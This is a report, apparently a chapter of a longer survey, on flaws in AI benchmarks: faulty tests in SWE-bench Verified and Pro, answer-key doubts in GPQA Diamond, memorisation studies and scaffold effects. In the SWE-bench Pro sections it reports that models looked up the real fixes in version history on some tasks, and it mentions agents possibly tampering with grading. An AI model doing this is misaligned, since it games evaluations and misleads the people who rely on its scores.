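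SWE-bench Verified also doesn't test system design. Even its few feature requests fit into programs whose structure other people chose long ago, so an agent never has to decide how to divide a new product into parts or which database to use.

Agents don't review other people's code, and nobody reviews theirs before it is graded. They can write tests to check their own work, but the quality of those tests isn't graded. The programmers who wrote the original pull requests had to include tests that the maintainers would accept, and the benchmark uses those tests to grade the agent.

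SWE-bench Verified doesn't test maintaining code over months or years, because each task starts from a fresh copy of the project and the agent's patch is discarded once the tests have run. The score doesn't drop if the patch is hard to understand or makes the next change more difficult.

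## Audits of the questions and tests

In early 2026, OpenAI re-examined SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark it had cleaned up eighteen months earlier. Progress had slowed, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team re-checked any fault that even one of them reported.

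OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the tasks (about 49), the tests were too narrow. They required a particular implementation detail and rejected patches that worked. In 18.8% (about 26), the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% (about 7) had various other faults.

### Two faulty tasks

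Pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that this tool ignored type hints, a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable holds. For code containing `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. This complaint became the task pylint-4551.

The programmer who fixed the problem wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name but the complaint doesn't mention. An agent could get the diagrams right and still fail because it gave its helper a different name. The import would fail, and none of the tests in that file would run. SWE-bench's makers had tried to remove such tasks, but they and the 2024 reviewers missed this one.

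The task sympy-18199 is about `nthroot_mod`, a function in the algebra library SymPy. It solves equations of the form *xⁿ* = *a* in modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division by some number *p* counts. A user noticed that when *p* divides *a* exactly, the function leaves out the solution zero. For example, 17 × 17 and 0⁵ both leave no remainder when divided by 17, so the function should list 0 as a fifth root of 17 × 17.

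The pull request behind this task fixed three issues and, among other changes, made the function work when *p* isn't prime. The task description contains only the issue about the missing zero, but the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### The 83.6% ceiling

About 82 tasks are faulty (59.4% of 138), or 16.4% of the full 500. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faults seemed to explain the slowdown fairly well.

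Within months, several models had scored above 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, failing only 15 tasks. Even if all 15 were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed the other 67, so most of the faulty tasks were possible to pass. Even o3 may have solved some of them occasionally, because OpenAI selected tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, which could include tasks it sometimes solved.

An agent can pass an unfair test by guessing well. For example, `get_annotation` is a fairly natural function name, and OpenAI accepts that some models might think of creating a function with that name. An agent can also reproduce the real fix from its training data. OpenAI suspected this when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

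So an agent can score above 83.6%, but a score well above it is still a warning sign, because it means the agent passed many tests that require something its instructions left out. The agent may have worked out the missing details from the project's habits in the surrounding code, which is a useful skill, or recalled them from memory, which won't help on a private codebase.

### How common are unfair tests?

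The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests are one of the most likely reasons for such failures. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks were faulty, about 297 would be, and a solver that failed them all would score about 41%, roughly half of what the best models were already getting. On the other 362 tasks, o3 regularly wrote patches that passed the tests, so few of those tests can be impossibly strict. By OpenAI's standard of fairness, the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably not far above 16.4%.

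Brand and Denain had arrived at a much lower figure in June 2025. They took five top entries from the benchmark's leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none had solved. They examined 40 of these and judged 14, or 35%, to be invalid. Applying that rate to all the unsolved tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two entries had solved raises this to 10%. Their final estimate was 5% to 10%. They considered their standard strict, and counted one task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes.

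This disagreement comes mainly from how many tasks the reviewers called faulty, and less from the choice of tasks. For a rate of 35% to produce 50 invalid tasks (10% of the benchmark), Brand and Denain's wider group must have contained about 143 tasks, close to OpenAI's 138. Both groups consisted of tasks that strong agents tended to fail, so they presumably overlapped a lot. OpenAI's six or more engineers per task, backed by a second team, would notice faults that two researchers miss. They may also have been quicker to call a test unfair. It's hard for outsiders to tell, because OpenAI didn't publish labels for individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

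A third check, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), looks even more reassuring. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed patches written by AI agents. The study is mainly about patches that had passed the tests, but the maintainers also reviewed 31 that had failed, covering 27 issues. They found valid patches among them for only one issue (3.7%). METR took this as support for treating a failed test as a real failure.

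That figure is compatible with OpenAI's. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests were fair to any correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches, and an agent can write a bad patch for a task whose tests are also unfair. METR's standard was also strict. A patch counted as valid only if the maintainer would have merged it, and the same maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had once accepted. If an agent fixed a bug with code too clumsy to merge and then failed an overly narrow test, METR would have counted the failure as deserved.

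The sample was also small, and METR says it wasn't random because the patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 19%.

| Reviewers | Tasks examined | How they were chosen | Judged faulty | Implied share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 138 | o3 didn't solve them consistently | 59.4% | At least 16.4% |
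| Brand and Denain | 40 | None of five leading entries solved them | 35% | 5–10% |
| METR | 27 | Agents' patches had failed the tests | 3.7% | Too small and unrepresentative to say |

Some tasks also fail for technical reasons unrelated to fairness. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 because they don't run reliably on its computers. Some of these tasks have tests that need internet access, and some need old versions of software that no longer work together. Leaving them out changed the score of a model at around 60% by only 0.1 percentage points. But the 16 tasks make up 3.2% of the benchmark, and the leading model now fails only 15 tasks, so the effect of such faults, which was small in 2025, could now be as large as the gap between the leader's score and a perfect one. SWE-bench's developers have repaired many such faults, so the risk is smaller on the current version.

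### Wrong fixes that pass

A test can also be too lenient and accept a patch that doesn't work. OpenAI's February audit could reveal little about this error because it covered tasks that o3 tended to fail. Lenient tests make tasks easier to pass, so most tasks with such tests would be among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

Such passes do occur. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran projects' whole test suites on patches written by models, not just the test files the benchmark uses. Some patches broke other parts of the program. Wang and colleagues also judged that even a project's full suite might miss new bugs. METR's maintainers likewise rejected some passing patches because the original bug remained or other code no longer worked.

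Brand and Denain warn that stricter tests, the obvious remedy, may be tests that only the gold patch can pass. Suppose a tester searches for inputs on which a model's patch and the gold patch give different results. Some differences will be bugs in the model's patch. Others will be cases that the issue left open, where the original programmer and the model made different choices. Someone has to go back to the issue to decide which is which, and this kind of judgement went wrong for pylint-4551.

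Unfair tests lower scores and lenient tests raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Strong agents write more correct patches for unfair tests to reject, and weak agents write more wrong patches for lenient tests to accept, so the errors probably make the gap between strong and weak agents look smaller than it is.

### The same problems in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public set had 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide from a company that sells tools for coding agents, describes how people tried to prevent unfair grading by rewriting the task descriptions, adding lists of requirements based on the tests and the gold patch, and specifying the functions and classes involved. In that format, an agent working on pylint-4551 should have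 learned about `get_annotation` from its instructions.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argued that the replacement was worse than the original. Its author, with help from Claude, had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks. A random sample represents the whole benchmark better than a sample of failures does, and it can also catch lenient tests, which were very common. For example, one task from the forum software NodeBB requires a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

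A task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has the opposite problem. Flipt's programmers mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the benchmark's tests date from before they corrected the mistake. One test checks whether 3 is not one of the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and passes only if the answer is "false", so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails the task.

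Scale AI's maintainers had already removed some tests on February 9, according to the *SWE-Bench Pro* code page, because they were outdated (a few required the year to be 2025) or had been included by accident. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the entire set and concluded that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. The commenter reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

Other organisations still adopted the benchmark. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, announced that it would track the benchmark on its public dashboard. Another fault was that the tasks came with the project's full version history, including changes made after the bug report, so an agent could look up the real fix instead of writing one. While preparing its runs, CAIS hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but cautioned that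 more capable models might find other ways around the test.

Datacurve, which was launching a competing benchmark, published its own audit in May. Morph reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the fix in this way on more than 12% of the tasks Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve also found that the tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Morph adds these figures together and says that roughly a third of attempts were graded wrongly. That is valid only if both figures are shares of all attempts. If 8.5% is a share of the wrong patches and 24% is a share of the correct ones, the overall error rate is between 8.5% and 24%.

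### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, audits the 731 public tasks. An automated filter first checked the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, AI agents explored each project's code and ran its tests, repeating the process several times, before a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

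The faults were mostly of four types:

- The tests insist on details that the description doesn't give.
- The description leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce.
- The tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.
- The description points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests.

In August, a user told Scale AI about a clear contradiction in a task from the music server Navidrome. The written instructions require a function to return an empty value, but the official test requires a value with the ID "1", so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

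The engineers and the AI agents differed most over tests that check too little. This was the most common verdict among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and among the agents for 4.1%. Both figures may well be too low, because nobody closely reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged. The engineers' figure may also have been inflated if they knew that every task they reviewed had been flagged, since that could have made them readier to find fault, even though they formed a judgement before seeing the filter's analysis.

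As with SWE-bench Verified, a broken task can still be solvable, and tests that check too little make a task easier to pass. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 70%, but the best result on the public set had already reached 80.3%.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it. It traced the benchmark's problems to the use of pull requests as the source of tasks. Programmers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, rather than to set a standard that every correct solution would meet. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

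OpenAI has a stake in these benchmarks. In developers' own figures, collected by Morph, Claude Fable 5 scores 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 58.6%, so OpenAI was criticising a test on which a competitor was well ahead. It again published no labels for individual tasks. However, the LessWrong post had found many of the same faults months earlier, and the commenter's estimate that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable fits reasonably well with a total of around 30% once other faults are included. The exact percentage is open to doubt, but a large minority of the tasks do seem to have been faulty.

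### Version 2

Scale AI released a second version of the public set on September 22, with 642 tasks instead of 731. Agents now work offline, and grading runs in a fresh copy of the test environment, which should make it harder to look up or tamper with the answer.

Dropping 89 tasks leaves at least 111 of the 200 to 249 that OpenAI considered broken. Scale AI may have repaired them, disagreed with OpenAI about them or missed the problem. Morph reports that all 642 gold patches pass their tests. This shows that the tasks can be solved, but not whether the tests would accept a different correct solution. The gold patch for pylint-4551, for example, passes because it contains the function its tests require.

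Results on the two versions aren't comparable, and quoted scores don't always include a version number. In late October, Scale AI's own public leaderboard still listed results for the original 731 tasks.

### Publishing audits alongside scores

Ganhotra's article, which is due to appear in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" to prevent repeats of this sequence. Under this rule, whoever publishes a score should also publish what reviewers found wrong with the benchmark, which unstated requirements the tests assume, and what was done about leaked answers. Ganhotra also wants them to report a second score on the tasks that pass the audit.

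The second score would be easy to produce if the auditors released their labels. Anyone with a list of OpenAI's 82 faulty tasks and a model's task-by-task results could calculate the model's scores on the other 418 and on the 82. A model that did about as well on the faulty tasks as on the sound ones would warrant scrutiny, because it would apparently have little trouble meeting requirements it was never told about. But developers could also use a public list to see which tasks reward guessing.

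Epoch AI has started external audits of benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, introduced Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews on October 8 as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported four new reviews, which graded one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed". Another four benchmarks had too little information available for a verdict. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and now describes 5% to 10% as its previous estimate of the benchmark's error rate.

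### GPQA Diamond's answer key

A multiple-choice question can go wrong in fewer ways than a coding task, because it has no hidden requirements and is graded only on the final answer. The main danger is a mistake in the answer key, or a question with two defensible answers. A model that correctly answers a wrongly keyed question loses the point, so each such question lowers a perfect solver's score by about half a percentage point.

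The specialists who checked the Diamond questions should have caught most wrong answer keys, but people in the same field can share a mistaken belief. Some of these specialists also seem to have chosen a different option before accepting the official answer, and people are easier to persuade that an answer is correct when they have just seen it marked as official.

Models' scores give a rough idea of how many answers in the key could be wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, so it disagreed with the key on about seven of the 198 questions. If it worked out its own answers, the key probably has no more than about seven errors, plus any where the model made the same mistake as the question's author. If it had memorised parts of the key, there could be more.

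The true maximum score is therefore uncertain. It may be 100% or a few points lower, in which case the leading models have already reached it. Specialists could narrow this down by answering the few questions that all the leading models miss, without seeing the answer key first. Until the maximum is known, a one-question lead at the top of the table could reflect slightly better scientific knowledge or one more answer that matches a mistake in the key.

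## Tests for memorised answers

A model whose answers match GPQA Diamond's answer key may have worked them out or memorised them. Evidence of memorisation may concern exposure, recall or inflation, which people often confuse. Exposure means that an item was in the model's training data. Recall means that the model can reproduce all or part of the solution from memory. Inflation means that the model scores higher than it would have without the exposure.

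Models don't retain everything in their training data, so exposure doesn't guarantee recall. Recall doesn't guarantee inflation either, because a model that can recite the fix for an easy bug might have fixed it anyway. Each way of looking for contamination bears on a different part of this chain:

| Study design | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search training data for the item | Exposure | Exact searches miss altered copies |
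| Ask the model to reproduce the solution | Recall | Hints can give the solution away, and short fixes can be guessed |
| Withhold information needed for the answer | Recall, if the model does worse on comparable unseen items | The model may infer the answer |
| Disguise the item | Inflation | The disguise may make the item harder |
| Compare with newer items | Inflation, if the newer items are equally hard | They may not be |
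| Leak some items during training on purpose | Inflation | Only someone who trains the model can do it |

The clearest results come from deliberately leaking some of the test questions into a model's training data. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained three small open models on 660 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and kept the other 659 out. If the two halves are equally hard, a larger gain on the leaked half must come from the leak or from chance. Outsiders can't run this experiment on GPT or Claude, so the evidence about leading models is less direct.

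The fixes in SWE-bench Verified are almost certainly in models' training data, because they were public for years before the benchmark existed. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a search by Zhou and colleagues that found 10.6% of the tasks in the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) searched snapshots of the public web from early 2025 and found a close copy of only one of 500 SWE-bench issues. The result depends heavily on where researchers search and what they count as a copy.

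### Asking models for the fix

In its February 2026 analysis, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach between turns and write the opening words of the other model's reply. One judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the questioned model produced, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases.

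All three models reproduced fixes or task text for some tasks. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks, so the probe shows that recall happens but not how common it is. The three examples OpenAI published also aren't equally strong evidence of recall.

Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of the Django task about line breaks in usernames. It produced a close version of the task description and both changes in the gold patch, down to the line numbers. It's hard to see how it could have done this without exposure to the task during training.

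When prompted about a change to the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced four lines of code and the comment above them. The gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in Astropy's code before the fix, and an agent working on the task would see them anyway. This is good evidence that the model had memorised some of Astropy's code, and weaker evidence that it had memorised the fix.

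Given the ID of django-11451 and most of the issue's title, GPT-5.2 named the right file and function and wrote Augustin's two lines. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines at the top of the function, where they break logins by email address. The recalled patch would therefore have failed the task.

OpenAI's example from django-14725 is more relevant to scores, because GPT-5.2 recalled the information while solving the task. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the remark that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" of Django. Django added it in version 4.1 and described it in public release notes.

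This kind of recall matters most on flawed tasks. When an issue is clear and the tests are fair, a capable agent can usually find a fix by reading the code, and recall mainly saves it time. Reading the code helps much less when the tests require a name that the issue doesn't state. The 31 supposedly near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2% of the benchmark. If it solved all 31 through recall, that would have raised its score by about as much as the record had risen in the previous six months. But it probably solved some by guessing well, and OpenAI may have overestimated the difficulty of others.

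In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common recall is. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and checked its replies for correct details that they hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed some sign of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and produced details of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which it could often infer from the issue. The experts apparently didn't repeat this with issues too new for the models to have seen, so there's no way to tell how much was inference. The 18% seems a better estimate of how often models know something about the fix itself.

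Researchers also look for signs of recall in finished solutions. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper about a newer coding benchmark, compares agents' solutions with the reference solutions. On test-writing tasks, the two typically share only about 10% of their added lines, which makes copying unlikely. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes having a model solve the same task in several isolated sessions and treating identical answers as a warning sign. Neither method suits SWE-bench Verified very well. The median fix is four lines long, so two programmers who had never seen the reference solution could easily write the same code. A patch can also look original and still depend on a remembered name such as `edit_only`.

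*SWE Atlas* also reports that Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline figures. Excluding these tasks should reduce score inflation, but only as far as the screen can detect memorisation.

### Taking the code away

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models an issue and the name of the project, but no code or list of files. Each model had to name a file that the real fix changed. The averages below come from the values in their chart:

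| Source of the issues | OpenAI's o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 67.0% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63.5% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50.0% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 50.4% |

(The text of the paper gives a higher range for the newer issues than the chart does, 50–68% instead of 43–59%.)

About 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified contain a file path or a line of code that points to the file. With such issues removed, o3 still scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified, 50% on the newer issues and 47% on the other projects.

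Liang and colleagues concluded that models had memorised individual tasks and become biased towards the 12 projects. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second. A general advantage on these projects should have helped models with the projects' newer issues, but they did no better on those than on issues from elsewhere. The 2024 review doesn't explain the drop in scores, since models scored nearly as high on the unreviewed part of SWE-bench. The large drop came with the newer issues, as we would expect if models were recalling answers, although older bugs may also be easier to locate.

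In another test, the researchers deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked models to write them again. Claude Opus 4's versions shared 34.9% of their five-token sequences with the real fixes on SWE-bench Verified, but 18.2% on the newer issues. Most models' code for the newer issues resembled the buggy version more than the corrected one.

Liang and colleagues then showed models only the code just before each change and asked them to continue. Each model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly on between 11.7% and 31.6% of the tasks. The researchers did not compare these results with newer issues, and some of the passages may be short enough to guess.

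Prathifkumar and colleagues set a harder version of the file test, in which the model had to name every file that the fix changed. They compared SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox, a set of bugs from other projects, and with newer tasks from a benchmark called SWE-rebench. These are their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Source of the issues | All files, from the issue alone | At least one file, from the issue alone | At least one file, given a list of files |
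|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% | 83.6% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% | 68.6% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% | 87.2% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% | 74.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about the same. Much of the gap in the first column probably comes from the number of files in each fix rather than from memorised answers. Requiring every file instead of just one lowers Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 31 points on BeetleBox, which suggests that BeetleBox fixes usually involve several files.

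The last column is closest to a real run, because an agent can always list the files. In that column, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the January 2025 issues than on SWE-bench Verified. Models have probably memorised where many of the fixes go, but an agent that can search the code may gain little from this.

### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues tested for inflated scores more directly by making the code look unfamiliar. Their software consistently replaces a project's own names, so that Django's `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and renames files and folders. It also rewords the issue, reorders functions and rewrites the code around the bug without fixing it. The software translates the agent's commands back so that they still run on the real project, and the usual tests grade the result.

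| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's results cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its larger drop isn't typical of the benchmark. In separate tests of the other three models, the new names caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issue didn't change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points.

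The new names could make a task harder even for a model that has memorised nothing, because "Query" suggests what a class does, while "Ledger" is misleading. On one Django task, an agent submitted the same patch with both sets of names, but took 217 actions with the new names and 37 with the originals.

To check whether the disguise simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues also tried it on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their interpretation, but the numbers are small. If the disguise had reduced the score by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved 14 or 15 tasks, and chance could easily hide a drop that small.

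The disguise also stops a model from using ordinary knowledge of Django, which isn't cheating and is useful to people who work on Django. But this knowledge won't help with a company's private code, so a drop of 6 to 11 points is a reasonable warning about using these three models there. All the models in the study score far below the current leaders, so their results may not carry over to a model that solves 97% of the tasks.

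### Newer tasks

Two projects automatically collect recent issues to test models on tasks they can't have seen. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, SWE-bench-Live. By June 2025 it had 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories, with monthly updates planned (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). Only models trained before a task appeared are sure not to have seen it, so the June 2025 set offers little protection against memorised answers when testing a model released in late 2026.

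The other project, SWE-rebench, marks a model's result in red if any of the tasks are older than the model. Its April 2026 leaderboard uses 57 tasks from February, drawn from 46 software projects. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. The record on SWE-bench Verified in late February was 80.9%, about 16 points higher than the best result on the new tasks.

Memorised answers may explain part of that gap, but new tasks can also be harder than the mostly simple, human-checked ones in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score doubled after the 2024 review removed some tasks, even though the remaining tasks had been public for as long as the removed ones.

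Scores on new tasks also change with the testing method and the batch of tasks. AI-Radar (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 51.7% of SWE-rebench's 48 tasks from January, so its score rose by 13.6 points in a month. Before the February round, SWE-rebench had removed a limit of 80 steps and started telling agents the names of some functions that the tests call. Chance may also account for some of the rise. If we treat 57 tasks as a random sample, a score of 65% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

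GPT-5.4-mini's results show roughly how such a gap might divide. It scored 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% on the newer tasks, a difference of 29.5 points. Disguising the code lowered its score by 11.2 points. If the disguise removed all the benefit of familiarity and didn't make the tasks harder in any other way, the remaining 18 points or so would come from harder tasks and other differences between the benchmarks. Neither assumption is safe, but memorisation probably accounts for less than half of this gap.

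Scores can also be inflated when the model hasn't memorised any answers. The *SWE-rebench* paper (2025) warns that developers often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench. New tasks would expose this too, but a lower score on them wouldn't show whether memorised answers or scaffold tuning had raised the original score.

Some researchers think memorisation has only a small effect on scores. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper's finding that difficulty doesn't depend on when an issue was resolved. That finding dates from 2023, when the best model solved only about 45 tasks. That is too few successes to reliably reveal a modest advantage on older issues, and later models may remember much more.

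### GPQA Diamond

There is much less evidence for GPQA Diamond. Xu and colleagues searched for all 448 GPQA questions and counted a question as copied if at least 80% of its overlapping 50-character passages appeared in the text they searched. They found no copies in two older collections, but those end in 2020 and 2022, before GPQA existed. In two web snapshots from early 2025, they found 4 questions (0.89%) in the first and 9 (2.01%) in the second. Some of the copies came from blogs and papers that quote a question as an example.

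At a rate of 2%, about four Diamond questions would have been on the web in early 2025, and they could add at most two points to a score. The true number may be higher, because an exact search misses reworded questions and those with differently formatted formulas, and web snapshots don't include everything that developers train on. The same method found only one SWE-bench issue in 500, even though models can recall details of many more.

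It is hard to find public tests of whether leading models can recite Diamond questions or do worse on reworded ones. The nearest evidence concerns MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a test of six models on 100 MMLU questions and two reworded versions of each. Rewording lowered scores most in law and ethics, where the researchers had also found the most contamination. But each subject had only about 17 questions, so one answer changed a subject's score by about six percentage points.

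*None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising a remembered answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 56.85% on MMLU and by 49.78% on a private set of exam questions that models were much less likely to have seen. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the awkward new format, and only the difference of about seven points is a plausible sign of memorisation. The same test on GPQA Diamond would need a similar private set for comparison.

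Rewording questions alone might also miss memorised answers, because a model that has learned the answer to a question about a particular molecule may still recognise the question when it is reworded. A better test would use new questions, written and checked in the same way as the originals. If a model did much worse on the new questions while new specialists did equally well on both sets, that would be good evidence that the model's original score was inflated. This test would be expensive because so many people have to check each question.

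Training on similar questions is harder to classify. Training a model on worked maths and science solutions, like those in Li and colleagues' experiment, can raise its GPQA score. This isn't contamination if none of the benchmark's questions are included, and it may teach the model some real science. But a developer who trains heavily on graduate-level multiple-choice questions could raise the score more than they improve the model's ability in other scientific work. Developers publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how common this is.

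The best models still give answers that differ from the answer key on several questions. This is weak evidence against wholesale memorisation, because a model that had memorised the entire key would probably reproduce its answers.

### Secrecy and canary strings

A canary string is a long, unique code that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can then search their training data for the code and remove any document that contains it. If a model can recite the code, it was probably trained on such a document. OpenAI recommends using canary strings and putting passwords on published benchmark files. Both safeguards depend on other people being careful. For example, someone who quotes a question in a blog post will probably leave the code out.

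Neither could have protected SWE-bench Verified. Its makers could have put a canary string in their own files, but not in the copies of Django's code and release notes already online.

Keeping the items private is safer, and OpenAI says it is investing in privately written benchmarks. But outsiders can't check private items for mistakes. The LessWrong audit of SWE-bench Pro, for example, was possible only because the tasks were public. Private items also don't stay completely secret when testers use a model through its developer's online service, because every test run sends the questions to the developer's computers.

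## Repeated runs and changed test conditions

A model's score can change even when the model and the test items stay the same. Testers choose the scaffold, the limit on how much text the model may produce, and the machine it works on, and each choice can affect the score. The score can also vary by chance, because language models generate text partly at random.

### Scaffolds

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model.

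The effect can be much larger. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on all 500 tasks in two scaffolds, ten times per setup. In nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal scaffold, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% and DeepSWE-preview 31.4%, a gap of 32 points. In R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview, the two models averaged 34.9% and 34.4%, so the gap shrank to half a point.

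*Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine leaderboard results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out from the command line. The scores range from 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, to 79.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. Companies that enter a leaderboard have good reason to tune their scaffolds to it, so some of that 22-point spread may not carry over to other work.

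A developer's own scaffold doesn't reliably help or hurt its model. GPT-5.5 did worse in OpenAI's Codex than in a bare scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, but CAIS found that GPT-5.4 did better in Codex than in a command-line scaffold on SWE-bench Pro.

One response is to give every model the same scaffold, as SWE-bench's makers do. They say they make only general fixes and don't tune it for higher scores. This removes one source of difference between results, but a fixed scaffold can still suit some models better than others, as R2E-Gym did. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require the exact versions of the model, scaffold, environment and dataset, plus at least one run that changes something other than the model. One run with a second scaffold would have been enough to show that Devstral-2's lead was fragile.

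### Limits, missing tasks and later code

When Epoch AI overhauled its SWE-bench Verified setup in February 2026, it re-ran key models, but its changelog doesn't list their old and new scores. Epoch also changed several things at once, including the token limits, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed to the rise in scores. Its default chart now shows only results from the new setup. If the chart mixed old and new results, some of the apparent progress in AI would come from the upgrade.

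Under the new limits, a model can use up to 2 million tokens of new text per task, including its reasoning, and reread up to 20 million tokens of stored text. The stored text is mostly the earlier conversation, which the model receives again at every step. A model that exceeds either limit must submit whatever it has done so far. Epoch AI has seen this only in unusual cases, such as a model stuck in a loop, so these limits probably have little effect on scores. Tighter limits could penalise models that solve tasks slowly.

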